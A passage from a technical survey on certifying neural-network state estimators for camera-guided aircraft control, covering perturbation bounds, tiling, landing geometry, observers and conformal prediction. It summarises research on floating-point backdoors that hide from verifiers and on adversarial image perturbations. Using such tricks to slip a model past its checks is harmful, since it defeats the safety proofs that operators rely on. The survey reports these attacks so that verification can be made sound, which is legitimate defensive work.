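Suppose the system has to stay between −1 and 1. At an estimate of 0.95, the verified set proves that the system is inside its limits, whereas the fixed radius allows states as high as 1.35. At −0.95, the two sets are nearly identical and both include states below −1. Runtime bounds are only worth computing if the network is less sensitive in some places than at its worst point.

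If the sensor error is +0.1, an estimate of −0.95 means a true state of −1.346, exactly at the bottom of the set, so the set's width isn't the result of loose bounds. Rober and colleagues hold the error at +0.1 throughout their simulation. If the real error were 0.2 while the verifier still assumed 0.1, the true state would be −1.717, far outside the set.

Sensitivity also varies with position in the landmark case, where the estimator is a trained network and ε is 0.05. When most of the landmarks lie near one diagonal of the area, their distances give redundant information about position along that diagonal and little about position across it. Rober and colleagues calculated this effect from the sensor's formula by comparing the two eigenvalues of JᵀJ/ε², where J is the matrix of derivatives of the four distances with respect to position. A large ratio between the eigenvalues means that the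 measurements determine position much better in one direction than in the other. The verified state sets were largest in roughly the same places where this ratio was largest. The verifier doesn't require J, which nobody can write down for a camera.

### Choosing ε

The verifier takes ε as given. Rober and colleagues use 0.021 for the taxiing images and treat the strength of the attack as known. Their simulated attackers stay within the limit the safety filter assumes, so the experiments show how the method performs when the limit is right, but not how to find the right limit.

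For some disturbances, an engineer can derive the bound ε. A camera that rounds brightness to 256 levels changes a pixel by at most half a level, or about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a range sensor, the maker may state a maximum error. Where noise has no maximum, as with Yang and Rinard's laser sensor, any ε gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

No such derivation exists for an attacker, because someone who can rewrite the image stream can turn a pixel from black to white as easily as change it by five grey levels. Researchers who attack image classifiers usually look for small changes because people don't notice them, but nobody looks at the images inside a taxiing aircraft's control loop. A small ε is easier to defend if a separate check rejects images that differ too much from the previous frame, or if the attacker can only interfere weakly with the sensor.

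The box contains every pattern of pixel changes up to 0.021, which is about five grey levels out of 255. Within this limit, the guarantee covers any combination of noise, compression errors, a slight change in exposure, and the worst pattern an attacker could compute.

Many ordinary changes are larger. Dirt on the lens can darken a few pixels completely. If the camera turns slightly and the edge of a white line moves by one pixel, a pixel on that edge may change by half the brightness range. Fog changes every pixel. Suppose asphalt has a grey value of 0.3, a painted line 0.9 and the fog 0.7, and the fog replaces 20% of the light from the scene. The asphalt then appears as 0.38 and the line as 0.86. To cover this change with a box, the designer would need an ε of 0.08, almost four times GUARDIAN's value. But a box of that size also contains every computed attack of up to 0.08 per pixel, so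 the output bounds would have to allow for all of those attacks too. Julian and colleagues needed only 0.028 to steer their aircraft off the taxiway.

Reducing the image's resolution can bring the effect of a small patch of dirt within ε. If each of the network's 128 inputs is the average of a larger area of the camera image, dirt that covers 2% of one area changes that input by at most 0.02, which fits within an ε of 0.021. For a larger patch, the designer can use a box with unequal sides, in which the pixels under the patch range from 0 to 1 and all the others stay within ε. The verifier handles this box in the same way. If the patch's position is unknown, the program has to repeat the calculation for each possible position, of which there are 105 for a 2 × 2 patch in an 8 × 16 image, and keep the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound. The resulting set is sound but may be too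 wide to use, since the patched pixels could contain anything, including a false piece of centreline.

The argument fails at a different step when the image shows the wrong runway. The camera works perfectly, so ỹ equals y and any ε is large enough. But if e came from images of other runways, the error on this one could be much larger than e, and increasing ε does not reliably fix this.

### Perturbations with few parameters

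Fog and camera motion change many pixels, but the changes depend on a few numbers. A verifier can work with those numbers instead of a separate range for each pixel.

At runtime, the perturbation set has to contain the clean images that could have turned into the received one. With a limit per pixel, the direction makes no difference, because if y is within ε of ỹ, then ỹ is within ε of y. For fog the designer has to reverse the effect. If a is the brightness of the fog, t is the fraction of light it replaces, and q is the received value of a pixel, then the clean value p is

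p = a + s(q − a), with s = 1/(1 − t)

For any t between 0 and 0.2, s lies between 1 and 1.25. In the example above, the received asphalt value of 0.38 becomes 0.7 + 1.25 × (0.38 − 0.7) = 0.3. The verifier can treat this formula as an extra layer in front of the network, with s as its only input. The perturbation set is then a line segment instead of a 128-dimensional box, so the verifier can feasibly split it into a hundred parts. Real fog thickens with distance and its brightness is uncertain, so a realistic model would need more parameters, plus a small ε to cover what the formula leaves out.

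In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) describe motion by angles and distances instead of limiting how much each pixel can change. They point out that a slight change in camera angle could change every pixel, so a per-pixel limit would have to be too loose to prove anything useful. They also allow each object in the scene to move separately.

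One of the test systems is Acrobot, a simulated pendulum made of two linked arms. A mask marks each arm's pixels. If the first arm is at angle θ₁, its part of the image rotates by θ₁. The second arm's part rotates by θ₂ and also shifts by (r cos θ₁, r sin θ₁), where r is the first arm's length in pixels, because the second arm hangs from the end of the first. Given a range of angles, an existing tool called DeepG bounds each pixel of each arm between two linear functions of the rotation and shift. The method then overlays the arms on the background, which requires multiplying pixel values by masks, and uses CROWN to bound the products. The resulting bounds on each pixel of the complete image still depend on the angles. CROWN carries these bounds through the control network, and the method combines the resulting range of commands with the equations of motion to find the states the system could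 reach next.

Estornell and colleagues computed such sets several steps ahead for three simulated systems with colour images of 100 × 100 pixels. They report that earlier methods could not compute a sound set under these transformations for even one step in two of these systems. Bounding the images alone took from 0.12 seconds for a single pendulum at 10 × 10 pixels to 26.2 seconds for Acrobot at 100 × 100. The sets became looser with each further step and tended to be looser for larger images.

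This method starts with a set of states and computes which images could follow, whereas a runtime estimator starts with an image. If a designer knows that a camera mount can twist by up to 2°, they could apply the same idea at runtime by bounding the network's output over all rotations of the received image by up to 2°. These rotations alone would not be enough, because rotating the image brings in corners that the camera never recorded, and those pixels would have to range from 0 to 1. Rotation also blends neighbouring pixels, so the designer would have to add a small ε to cover the difference between the original image and the one recovered by turning it back.

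A moving camera causes a further problem outdoors, because near objects shift more than distant ones when the camera changes position. The method of Estornell and colleagues requires a scene that can be separated into objects whose appearance follows from the state. They consider it well suited to training in simulation, but say real scenes would need additional guarantees about how closely the simulation matches them.

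### Detecting images outside the specification

A single image can sometimes show that one of the premises is false, but it can't prove that they all hold. Before deployment, Yang and Rinard computed one box for each small cell of camera positions on their simulated road. Their detector flags any image that falls outside all of these boxes.

They tested the detector on 500 ordinary views of the road, 500 views with random noise in every pixel, and 500 views of a wider road with a double centreline. It accepted all the ordinary views and flagged all the others. Searching every box took 1.04 seconds per image, so they used the network's estimate to narrow the search. They had proved that the network errs by at most 12.66 length units in offset and 7.13° in angle on any image from the modelled road. If an image is legitimate, the true position must be within those limits of the estimate, so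 the program can skip every cell further away. At most about 4% of the cells remain. This reduced the search time to 0.04 seconds per image, with the same results.

This detector would be too strict for a system such as GUARDIAN, because it flags slightly noisy images that the state set is supposed to tolerate. A designer could relax the test to check whether any stored box contains an image within ε of the received one. If none does, the controller should stop relying on the state set, because the clean image cannot be within ε of the received one if the model of the scene is right. If some boxes do, the true position must lie in one of the matching cells, so the search would produce a state set without any bounds on the network.

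That requires a complete model of what the camera can see. Yang and Rinard's road is an idealised drawing with two state variables. On a real runway, tyre marks and changing light would put almost every image outside boxes computed from such a drawing. This kind of detector also cannot detect that a genuine image was taken in the wrong place. If an attacker replays a picture taken on the centreline while the aircraft drifts to the left, the picture still falls inside one of the boxes. To detect the replay, the system has to compare the image with other information, such as the aircraft's recent motion.

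### Rounding errors

The proof that output bounds are sound treats numbers as exact, but a computer rounds the result of most operations. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. In 64-bit arithmetic, the result is 1. The order of the terms also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both. A neuron may add hundreds of products, and the order depends on the software library, the processor, and the number of images the computer processes at once.

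Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit these rounding errors. They attacked two image classifiers checked with MIPVerify, a verifier designed to give exact answers. They dimmed each image until MIPVerify could only just prove that no allowed perturbation would change its label. They then took the perturbed image that came closest to changing the label and randomly altered its pixels by up to 0.0000002. This changed the rounding errors, sometimes enough to change the label. The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, which covered 64 images, each tested with five implementations of the same network. One implementation, which used a fast convolution method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the successes.

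CROWN verified 29 of the 32 original digit images that Jia and Rinard gave it. It verified none of the dimmed versions, and so made no false claims about them, because its bounds are too loose to prove such close cases. However, loose bounds do not reliably prevent false claims. When Jia and Rinard were free to choose the weights, they built a network for which CROWN proved a claim that was false in all five implementations.

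Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid a backdoor in a digit classifier. One neuron computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, and the network gives wrong answers whenever the result is 0. With the same weights, the classifier was correct on 98.11% of test images in 64-bit arithmetic and on 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. In other versions, the backdoor depends on the order of addition. Adding 512 ones, then 2⁵³, then −2⁵³ gives 512 in 64-bit arithmetic, but starting with 2⁵³ gives 0 because each 1 is lost to rounding. All eight verifiers they tested, including β-CROWN, missed the backdoor that depends on precision and the hardest of the three that depend on order. Szász and colleagues conclude that a verifier's result can be correct for the network in exact arithmetic but wrong for the program that runs.

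How much this matters may depend on whether someone has tampered with the network. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) examined a program that certifies classifiers from their Lipschitz constants and does its own calculations without rounding. On three ordinarily trained 32-bit networks, he found false certificates only for perturbations of Euclidean size between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual sizes of 0.141 to 0.3, he found none among the test images. He did find them at those sizes after adding a bias of a million or more to each neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect in the output layer. The two changes cancel almost completely in exact arithmetic but leave large rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. On the colour-image network, this produced at least 370 false certificates, 7.9% of those issued.

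At lower precision, false certificates appear at distances closer to practical sizes. When Murray ran the unmodified networks in 16-bit arithmetic, these distances were between about 0.0004 and 0.009. Small onboard computers often use reduced precision to save time and power, so a designer can't assume that results for 32-bit networks apply to them.

These experiments all concern classifiers, where a tiny error can change the label if two scores are almost equal. A state estimate has no such threshold, so if rounding shifts it by a thousandth of a millimetre, the state set only has to be that much wider. For an ordinarily trained estimator in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding is probably negligible compared with e. But a designer who adds a margin for it still needs to prove that the margin is large enough. Jia and Rinard warn against guessing the margin, for instance by verifying for 0.1 and claiming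 0.09999, because there is no fixed limit on how much a network's weights can amplify rounding errors.

### Matching the bounds to the right network

Szász and colleagues want verifiers to bound the output of the deployed network. The containment proof has a slightly different requirement, which is that the output bounds and e refer to the same function L. The state set depends on these two quantities, not on the estimate that the aircraft's computer produces in operation. The verifier computes the bounds from the weights, while someone may have measured e by running the network on a large collection of images.

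In practice they may not. An engineer might measure e on a graphics processor with many images at a time, while the verifier works through the layers in another order or at another precision. If the two versions of the network differ by at most δ for every image in the perturbation set, the state set has to become

[lower output bound − δ − e, upper output bound + δ + e]

If the versions match, the set remains valid even if the aircraft's computer evaluates the network incorrectly. The wrong estimate might lead the controller to issue a dangerous command, but the safety filter checks that command against the state set. A backdoor like the one Szász and colleagues built would still be dangerous if it changed the network's behaviour between the measurement of e and the verifier's calculation. The value of e would then describe one network and the output bounds another, and the backdoor's designer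 could make δ as large as they wished.

The most direct way to control δ is to make the verifier follow the same arithmetic as the network. For sums, the simplest part of a network's computation, Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds contain the computed result if the verifier adds the numbers in the same order and precision, rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. They expect the same to hold for bound propagation through a whole network. If the order is unknown or changes from run to run, the guarantee fails, and sorting the numbers by size first doesn't restore it. They suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard. *TAO* (2025), a paper on checking neural-network results computed on someone else's hardware, notes that developers can force a fixed order, but that this slows computation considerably and takes considerable engineering effort.

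Murray instead calculates a limit on δ for the whole perturbation set, layer by layer, and adds it to what the certificate must allow for. His check takes milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor and covers networks with fully connected layers and ReLU-type activations, with perturbations measured by Euclidean distance. A box of 0.021 per pixel in 128 dimensions fits inside a ball of radius 0.24, which is within the range he tested. Allowing for rounding can itself make a verifier too cautious. When Murray ran GPUPoly, an existing verifier that does this, in 32-bit arithmetic, it could certify almost nothing on four of five networks.

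Jia and Rinard suggest removing the rounding errors. If every weight is a multiple of one fixed number and every activation a multiple of another, each exact sum is a multiple of the product of those two numbers. As long as the computer's error is less than half that product, rounding the sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value. Every implementation then gives the same result, whatever order it adds the terms in. However, the designer has to train the network in this restricted form.

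A designer could also verify the program code itself, including its arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general-purpose software verifiers on 912 such problems. The tool with the most correct answers got 375 right and 69 wrong. Most of the other tools ran out of time or memory, or returned no verdict, on the large majority of the problems.

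The onboard version of the network may also differ by more than rounding. It may use 8-bit weights, scale the images differently, or include a later round of training. The values of δ could then be large, and a proof that covers only rounding would not apply. The simplest remedy is to measure e again on the exact version whose output the verifier bounds, with the same image processing.

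## How far a clean estimate can lie from the truth

Output bounds limit how much the network's estimate can vary within the perturbation set. They contain no information about where the aircraft really is, so they cannot replace the clean-input error bound e.

For example, a network with all its weights set to zero estimates an offset of 0 m from every image, so its output bounds are [0, 0], the tightest possible, for any ε. But on a runway that extends 10 m either side of the centreline, the estimate can be wrong by 10 m. With e = 10 m, the state set is always the full width of the runway, so it contains the true offset but is useless for control. If a designer instead combined this network with the 0.7 m error bound from the taxiing example, the state set would run from −0.7 m to 0.7 m even when the aircraft was 8 m off the centreline.

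A network can also be partly insensitive, for example if its estimate is always half the true offset. Its output bounds are then about half as wide as an accurate network's, but its error reaches 5 m at the runway edge, which adds 10 m to the width of the state set. It gives a smaller set than an accurate network with an e of 0.7 m only if the accurate network's output bounds are more than 17.2 m apart. A designer who trains a network for narrow output bounds therefore also has to monitor e.

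Testing gives only a lower limit for e, because some untested state may produce a larger error. A proof of an upper limit has to cover every state in the operating region, so it needs a model of which observations each state can produce. Researchers have based such models on a complete drawing of the scene, on the geometry of a single known marking, and on the plant's equations of motion with a formula for the sensor.

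### Tiling the state space

Yang and Rinard start from a drawing. Their program, Tiler, cuts the operating region into small cells, or tiles, and bounds the network's error in each one. Take a cell in which the true offset lies between l and u. Tiler first computes a box that contains every image the camera could record from any position in the cell. A verifier then bounds the network's output over that box, which gives an estimate between l′ and u′. The error is largest when the estimate and the truth are at opposite ends of their ranges, so

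error bound for the cell = max(u′ − l, u − l′)

If the true offset in a cell is between 2.0 m and 2.1 m and the estimate is between 1.8 m and 2.5 m, the error is at most max(2.5 − 2.0, 2.1 − 1.8) = 0.5 m. The largest such bound over all cells is a proven value for e if the cells cover the whole operating region, each box contains all the images from its cell, and the output bounds are sound.

Only the box depends on the camera. For each pixel, Tiler follows a ray from the pixel through the camera's focal point to the scene. As the camera moves within the cell, the point where the ray meets the road sweeps over a small patch, and the darkest and brightest values in that patch are the pixel's limits.

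The test scene is a straight road with a centreline and two side lines, each 50 length units from the centre. The camera can be up to 40 units off the centreline and turned by up to 60° either way. The network estimates the camera's offset and angle from a 32 × 32 greyscale image. The range of offsets and angles is divided into 960,000 cells of 0.1 units by 0.1°, and each cell requires solving four optimisation problems.

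The image detector narrows its search using limits set by the resulting e, 12.66 units and 7.13°. The worst-case offset bound is 15.8% of the 80-unit range, or 3.2 m on a runway 20 m wide. In 99% of the operating region, the offset error is provably below 2.65 units, or about 0.66 m on the same runway.

To see how much of this was conservatism, Yang and Rinard generated images from a finer grid of positions and measured the network's errors. The largest were 9.12 units in offset and 4.08° in angle. The true maximum offset error is therefore between 9.12 and 12.66 units, and most of the 12.66-unit bound is network error. A better verifier could not bring e below 9.12, but retraining the network might.

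Part of the remaining gap comes from the formula, which allows the estimate to be at one end of a cell while the state is at the other. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the estimator is exact on clean observations. If we tile its states in steps of 0.1, the output bounds for each cell equal the cell's limits, so the formula gives an error bound of 0.1 although the true error is 0. The rest of the gap arises because each box contains images that no camera position in the cell would produce. Both effects shrink as the cells get smaller.

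The linear pixel bounds of Estornell and colleagues could reduce both effects without smaller cells. Because these bounds are functions of the state, a verifier could bound the difference between estimate and state as a single expression, in which much of the dependence on the state would cancel.

Smaller cells mean more problems to solve, but larger cells make each problem harder because more neurons become unstable. In the road tests, the total time was lowest at a cell size of about 0.2. Yang and Rinard therefore also tried *adaptive tiling*, which starts with large cells and divides a cell into four only if its error bound is too large or the solver runs out of time. With error limits of 2.65 units and 3.69°, adaptive tiling verified 99.7% of the operating region in about 9 hours, while a uniform grid fine enough to verify as much took 45.5 hours. More than 80% of the region passed at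 the initial cell size.

A runtime system can use the individual cell bounds instead of the worst one. Suppose the output bounds for the offset are 10 and 12 units. With e = 12.66, the true offset is between −2.66 and 24.66. If every cell in that range has an error bound of at most 3, the range shrinks to between 7 and 15. If every cell in the new range has a bound of at most 2.5, it shrinks again to between 7.5 and 14.5. Each step is valid because the true state must lie in one of the remaining cells. Yang and Rinard define a similar local bound, the largest value among the boxes that contain the image, but a perturbed image may lie outside all of the boxes.

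In their other test, a laser sensor measures 32 × 32 distances to a roadside sign, and a network classifies the sign as a square, a triangle or a circle. For a classifier, each cell either passes or fails. The network was provably correct on 96.9% of the operating region with 5,400 cells per shape, and on 98.6% with 21,600. Adaptive tiling reached the same 98.6% in about a fifth of the time. Every triangle cell passed. Yang and Rinard inspected some of the failed cells and found misclassified readings that did not resemble the sign at all and were included only because the box was too large. Others looked like ordinary measurements of the correct shape, so some of the failures may reflect real weaknesses in the network.

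The number of cells grows quickly with the number of state variables. If the road problem also included the camera's height, divided into 100 steps, it would need 96 million cells, and the 15-hour calculation would take about 1,500 hours, or two months. Position and orientation in space together have six variables, too many for a fine uniform grid. Yang and Rinard expect the method to work for problems with few state variables, even if the observations have many components.

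The proof assumes that the drawing is the world: a flat road of known width, uniform brightness and a camera with known optics.

### Camera geometry and a landing estimator

A complete drawing is not needed if the state can be worked out from one object of known shape. In *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023) use the two edge lines of a runway to estimate the aircraft's state, which is its pitch, altitude, sideways position and distance from the runway. They record the scene with an event camera, whose pixels respond to changes in brightness, and treat each image as black and white, with every pixel 0 or 1.

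For an ideal pinhole camera, simple formulas give the position of each line's end in the image. The horizontal distance from the image centre is

pixels from centre = focal length in pixels × sideways distance / forward distance

Their camera has a focal length of about 533 pixels, so a line end 0.1 m to the side and 1.7 m away appears about 31 pixels from the image centre. A line has two ends, each with a column and a row, and these four numbers determine the four components of the state.

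Santa Cruz and Shoukry divide the possible values of the four numbers into boxes of radius r. For each box they compute which pixels the runway could light up. They write the drawing of a line as a small neural network whose weights come from the camera's measurements instead of training, and bound its output with a technique called *mixed monotonicity*. If a function only increases on an interval, its extreme values are at the ends. If it sometimes decreases, but never with a slope below −0.2, then adding 0.2x to it gives a function that only increases. On an interval [a, b] it follows that

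f(a) − 0.2(b − a) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(b) + 0.2(b − a)

The same correction works separately for each input of a network, once the program has limits on the network's slopes.

When an image arrives, the system checks it against every box. For each box, it blanks the pixels that the runway could not light up from any state in that box, then checks whether what remains is a line that the box could produce. It describes each line by its angle and its distance from a corner of the image, a standard method called the Hough transform. The box that matches contains the true state. A separately trained network also estimates the state from the filtered image. The system uses this estimate if it is in the matching box, and otherwise uses the centre of the box.

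The error bound follows from the size of the box. The four numbers for the estimate and for the true state are all within r of the box's centre, so they differ by at most 2r each, and the straight-line distance between the two points is at most √4 × 2r = 4r. Converting back to the state can magnify this by at most Lip, the Lipschitz constant of the inverse formulas, so the error is at most

4 × Lip × r

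This bound applies only to the combined system. Before the check, the trained network's estimate could be wrong by any amount. A controller that can act on sets could skip the estimate and use the matching box directly.

The experiment was small. The "runway" was 0.3 m long, and the 27 boxes covered altitudes from 0.8 m to 1 m and distances from 1.6 m to 1.8 m. The sideways position, which matters most in the taxiing example, was fixed at zero. Preparation took about 20 minutes per box, 9 hours in all. In the two tests that Santa Cruz and Shoukry describe in detail, the errors were 0.0777 and 0.045. They say both are below the bound, but they give no value for Lip, so we can't calculate the bound or tell how tight it is.

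The proof still holds with other objects in the image if nothing else in the scene looks like a runway and no other object or noise touches the pixels that the runway could occupy when viewed from within the correct box. A parallel taxiway could violate the first condition, and a vehicle at the runway's edge could violate the second. Santa Cruz and Shoukry argue that more intricate markings make false matches less likely.

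A later method gives a bound for the trained network itself. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, consider any flat object of known shape, such as a traffic sign, and all six components of the camera's *pose*, its position and orientation. They compute the object's image at every point of a grid of poses and measure the network's largest error m on those images. With η for the grid spacing, their error bound is

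(η + κ)(Lip₁ × Lip₂ + 1) + m

Here Lip₁ limits how fast the image can change with the pose, and Lip₂ limits how fast the estimate can change with the image. The true pose is within η of some grid pose, where the error is at most m. Moving from that grid pose to the true pose changes the pose by at most η and the estimate by at most Lip₁ × Lip₂ × η. Adding the three terms gives the formula without κ. The κ allows for different poses that produce the same image, since a movement much smaller than a pixel may leave a black-and-white image unchanged.

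If η = 0.01, κ = 0.005, Lip₁ × Lip₂ = 2 and m = 0.02, the error is at most 0.015 × 3 + 0.02 = 0.065. Making the network more accurate on the grid reduces only the 0.02 term. Halving η reduces the other term, but a six-dimensional grid then needs 64 times as many poses.

The object must be fully visible, and the received image may differ from the computed one by no more than a set amount of pixel noise. Santa Cruz and colleagues also exclude orientations that produce the same image, unless they are within κ of each other, because no network could tell them apart from an image. A plain octagon, for example, looks the same after a turn of 45°.

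### Computing the set of poses directly

*Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) uses similar camera geometry but no learned estimator. Its program takes an image and computes a set of poses that contains the true one, so it needs neither output bounds nor e.

The program does most of its computation before deployment. It divides the range of possible poses into boxes and computes an *enclosing image* for each, in which a pixel is lit if any pose in the box could light it. It represents each box as a polynomial zonotope, a zonotope whose variables can also be multiplied together, and replaces sines and cosines with straight lines plus an error margin. For an angle θ between 30° and 90°, for example, sin θ is always within 0.0602 of 0.4851θ + 0.2981, with θ in radians. The program then rotates, shifts and projects the marking's corners to get a small image region for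 each corner, and lights every pixel in the smallest convex shape around these regions. If the error margins are too large relative to the linear part, it splits the box and tries again.

At runtime, the program compares the received image with every enclosing image. In the noise-free case, it discards a box if even one lit pixel falls outside that box's enclosing image, because no pose in the box could have produced that pixel. The comparison is fast because all the images are black and white.

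The program then narrows each remaining box. Suppose a box covers a range of sideways positions, described by a variable t from −1 to 1, and a corner of the marking appears at column 100 + 20t, give or take 2. If the lit pixels that could contain that corner are in columns 110 to 114, the corner is between 109.5 and 114.5, allowing for the width of a pixel. So 20t is between 7.5 and 16.5, and t is between 0.375 and 0.825. This one corner rules out more than three quarters of the box. The real calculation has six variables, and every corner adds inequalities. The state set is the union of all the narrowed boxes.

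Ladner and colleagues tested this on simulated landings, with 100 random poses and images of 200 × 200 pixels. They used three standard runway markings: the number 30, the letter R and a row of stripes. The table shows average volumes as a share of all the poses considered.

| Marking | Boxes | Preparation | Boxes kept | Volume after discarding | Volume after narrowing | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
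| 30 | 5,979 | 1.86 h | 41.6 | 1.29% | 0.16% | 2.81 s |
| R | 3,966 | 0.53 h | 28.5 | 4.28% | 0.30% | 2.10 s |
| Stripes | 1,405 | 0.17 h | 30.8 | 4.82% | 0.64% | 2.10 s |

The set contained the true pose every time. The sets are wider than their small volumes suggest, because the volumes are six-dimensional. A set that spans 34% of the range in each of six directions has only 0.16% of the volume. The simulated distances ranged from 50 to 350 units, so such a set would span about 100 units of distance. The real sets may be narrow in some directions and wide in others, and Ladner and colleagues find them tighter when the camera is close to the runway. A controller that depends on the sideways offset would need the set's width in that direction, which the volume doesn't give.

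Another test used 138 real images of a road sign from an event camera at 640 × 480 pixels, with the true poses measured by a motion-capture system. Because real images contain noise, the test used a *noise budget*, which let up to 1% of the pixels (3,072) differ from the ideal image. On the raw images, the average set had 5.54% of the volume and took 3.39 seconds to compute. Removing some of the noise first reduced these averages to 1.17% and 2.14 seconds. Every set again contained the true pose.

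Under this budget, a few thousand pixels can change completely but all the others must be exact, whereas a box of radius ε lets every pixel change slightly. The budget also assumes that noise doesn't switch off any pixel along the edges of the marking, which Ladner and colleagues justify by the reliability of event cameras at detecting edges. Snow on a runway marking would break this assumption even if it covered far fewer than 3,072 pixels. The 1% is also an empirical figure, so the guarantee for real images depends partly on measurement.

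The times are too long for a loop that runs ten times a second. The average was 1.47 seconds at 100 × 100 pixels and 4.50 seconds at 500 × 500. The program is written in Matlab, and Ladner and colleagues expect a faster language and a graphics processor to help. Even a slow result could be useful alongside a learned estimator. If the assumptions behind both methods hold, the true state is in both sets, so the controller only has to allow for their overlap, which can be much smaller than either set. For a moving aircraft, the slow method's set would first have to be widened by the distance the aircraft could have travelled since the image was taken.

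### Error bounds from observer theory

A single image can show offset and heading, but some sensors measure only part of the state. If a sensor measures only position, the speed must be estimated from how the position changes. Control engineers do this with an *observer*, a simulated system that runs alongside the plant and receives its sensor measurements.

A Kazantzis–Kravaris/Luenberger (KKL) observer relies on a change of coordinates. For a plant with ẋ = f(x) and measurement y = h(x), where a dot means the rate of change, designers look for a function T such that z = T(x) obeys

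ż = Az + By

where A is a matrix that makes z die away if there is no measurement. The observer runs the same equation from an arbitrary starting value ẑ. Because the plant's z and the observer's ẑ receive the same y, the difference between them also dies away. After a while ẑ is almost equal to T(x), and inverting T gives the state.

There is usually no formula for T or its inverse, so researchers train a network for each. In *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural KKL Observers*, Berin-Costain, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on how far the resulting estimate can be from the truth. The observer runs only the inverse network, while the network for T is used in training and in the proof.

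The bound combines three quantities. R is the largest amount by which the trained T violates the equation for ż, E is the largest error from converting a state to z and back with the two networks, and Lip is the Lipschitz constant of the inverse network. In one dimension, the difference w between ẑ and the trained T(x) obeys

ẇ = −aw + r, with |r| at most R

Whenever |w| is larger than R/a, the term −aw outweighs r and w shrinks, so |w| eventually settles at R/a or below. In several dimensions a factor √Γ replaces 1/a. For the matrices in this study it equals 1 divided by the slowest rate in A. The inverse network can magnify w by at most Lip, and E is added on top:

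eventual error ≤ Lip × √Γ × R + E

Berin-Costain and colleagues certify R, Lip and E with α,β-CROWN. They test on two oscillators, each with two state variables, one of which the sensor measures.

| System | Lip | √Γ | R | E | Bound on the eventual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse Duffing | 235.7 | 1 | 0.000513 | 0.0598 | 0.121 + 0.060 = 0.181 |
| Van der Pol | 23 | 0.5 | 0.0077 | 0.023 | 0.089 + 0.023 = 0.112 |

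The Duffing network satisfies its equation about fifteen times more closely, but its inverse is ten times as sensitive, and its bound is larger.

Measurement noise has a much stronger effect. Berin-Costain and colleagues added noise of up to 0.033 to the Van der Pol measurements, 1% of their peak value. This raises the bound from 0.112 to 0.685, because the noise adds Lip × 0.756 × 0.033 = 0.573, where 0.756 follows from A and B. For comparison, the measured variable ranges only from about −2.1 to 2.1. The researchers give no result with noise for the Duffing observer, but the same formula multiplies noise by about 356 there, so a measurement error of 0.01 would add about 3.6 to the bound.

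Much of this may be conservatism, because Lip is the inverse network's sensitivity at its worst point. A runtime verifier could instead use the network's sensitivity near the current ẑ. With noise, the trained T(x) eventually stays within 0.5 × 0.0077 + 0.756 × 0.033 = 0.029 of ẑ. The verifier could bound the inverse network's output over all values within 0.029 of ẑ, and the designer could then widen those bounds by E = 0.023. The result would be a state set of the kind derived earlier, with ẑ as the observation, 0.029 as ε and E as e. Berin-Costain and colleagues do not compute this set, but their certificates supply the radius and the margin it needs.

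A runtime verifier would also repair a weak point in the proof. Lip is certified only for values of z that the trained T produces from states in the region. With noise or a small error, ẑ can lie slightly outside those values, where nobody has bounded the inverse network's slope. The verifier would cover the whole neighbourhood of ẑ, including any part outside those values.

The guarantee applies only after the observer has settled. The error can be much larger at start-up, although the proof also shows how quickly it declines. The guarantee also requires the plant to follow the assumed equations exactly and stay in the certified region. This region is easy to find for the Duffing system, which conserves energy, so a box around all states up to a certain energy is enough. The Van der Pol system approaches a repeating loop, and the certificate covers a collection of small boxes around the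 loop. Neither system has a control input, so the result doesn't yet cover systems such as an aircraft that someone is steering.

### Allowing for an imperfect model

All these proofs can allow for some difference between the model and reality if the designer can bound it. If every pixel of a real clean image is within μ of its value in the drawing, a designer using tiling can widen each cell's box by μ before running the verifier, as Yang and Rinard do for laser noise. The resulting e then also holds for real images. Ladner and colleagues' method can use ranges instead of exact values for the camera's optics or the marking's shape, so the set can still be valid when a marking is slightly worn or misplaced.

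Finding μ is the difficult part. One could estimate it by photographing the runway from surveyed positions and comparing each picture with the drawing, but a μ large enough to cover even a slightly misplaced line would make e very large. The comparison also covers only the pictures taken, so μ is an estimate from data even though everything computed from it is proven.

A designer could use the same surveyed photographs to measure the network's errors directly, without the drawing. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* uses this statistical approach.

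## Error bounds estimated from data

An engineer can measure e directly by towing the aircraft along the runway with an accurate position sensor on board and comparing the network's estimate for each image with the true state. With conformal prediction, the engineer can use these recordings to calculate a bound that future errors will stay below with a chosen probability. This method requires no model of the camera, the scene or the network, but it cannot prove a limit on the worst error.

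### Conformal prediction for an estimator

Suppose the engineer has N images, each from a separate run. The *score* of an image is the size of the network's error on it, for example the distance in metres between estimated and true offset. To get a bound that a new error exceeds with probability at most δ, the engineer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

k = (N + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

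With 99 images and δ = 0.05, k is 95, so e is the 95th smallest error. With 18 images, k is 19, but there are only 18 errors, so the method gives no finite bound. A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 images, and a 99% guarantee requires at least 99.

If the error on a new image and the 99 recorded errors are *exchangeable*, which means that reordering them does not change their joint probability, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the 95th smallest recorded error only if its rank is 96 or higher, which has a probability of 5%. The proof uses only the ranks of the errors, so their size and distribution don't matter. The method therefore also works for a bad network, though e will be large.

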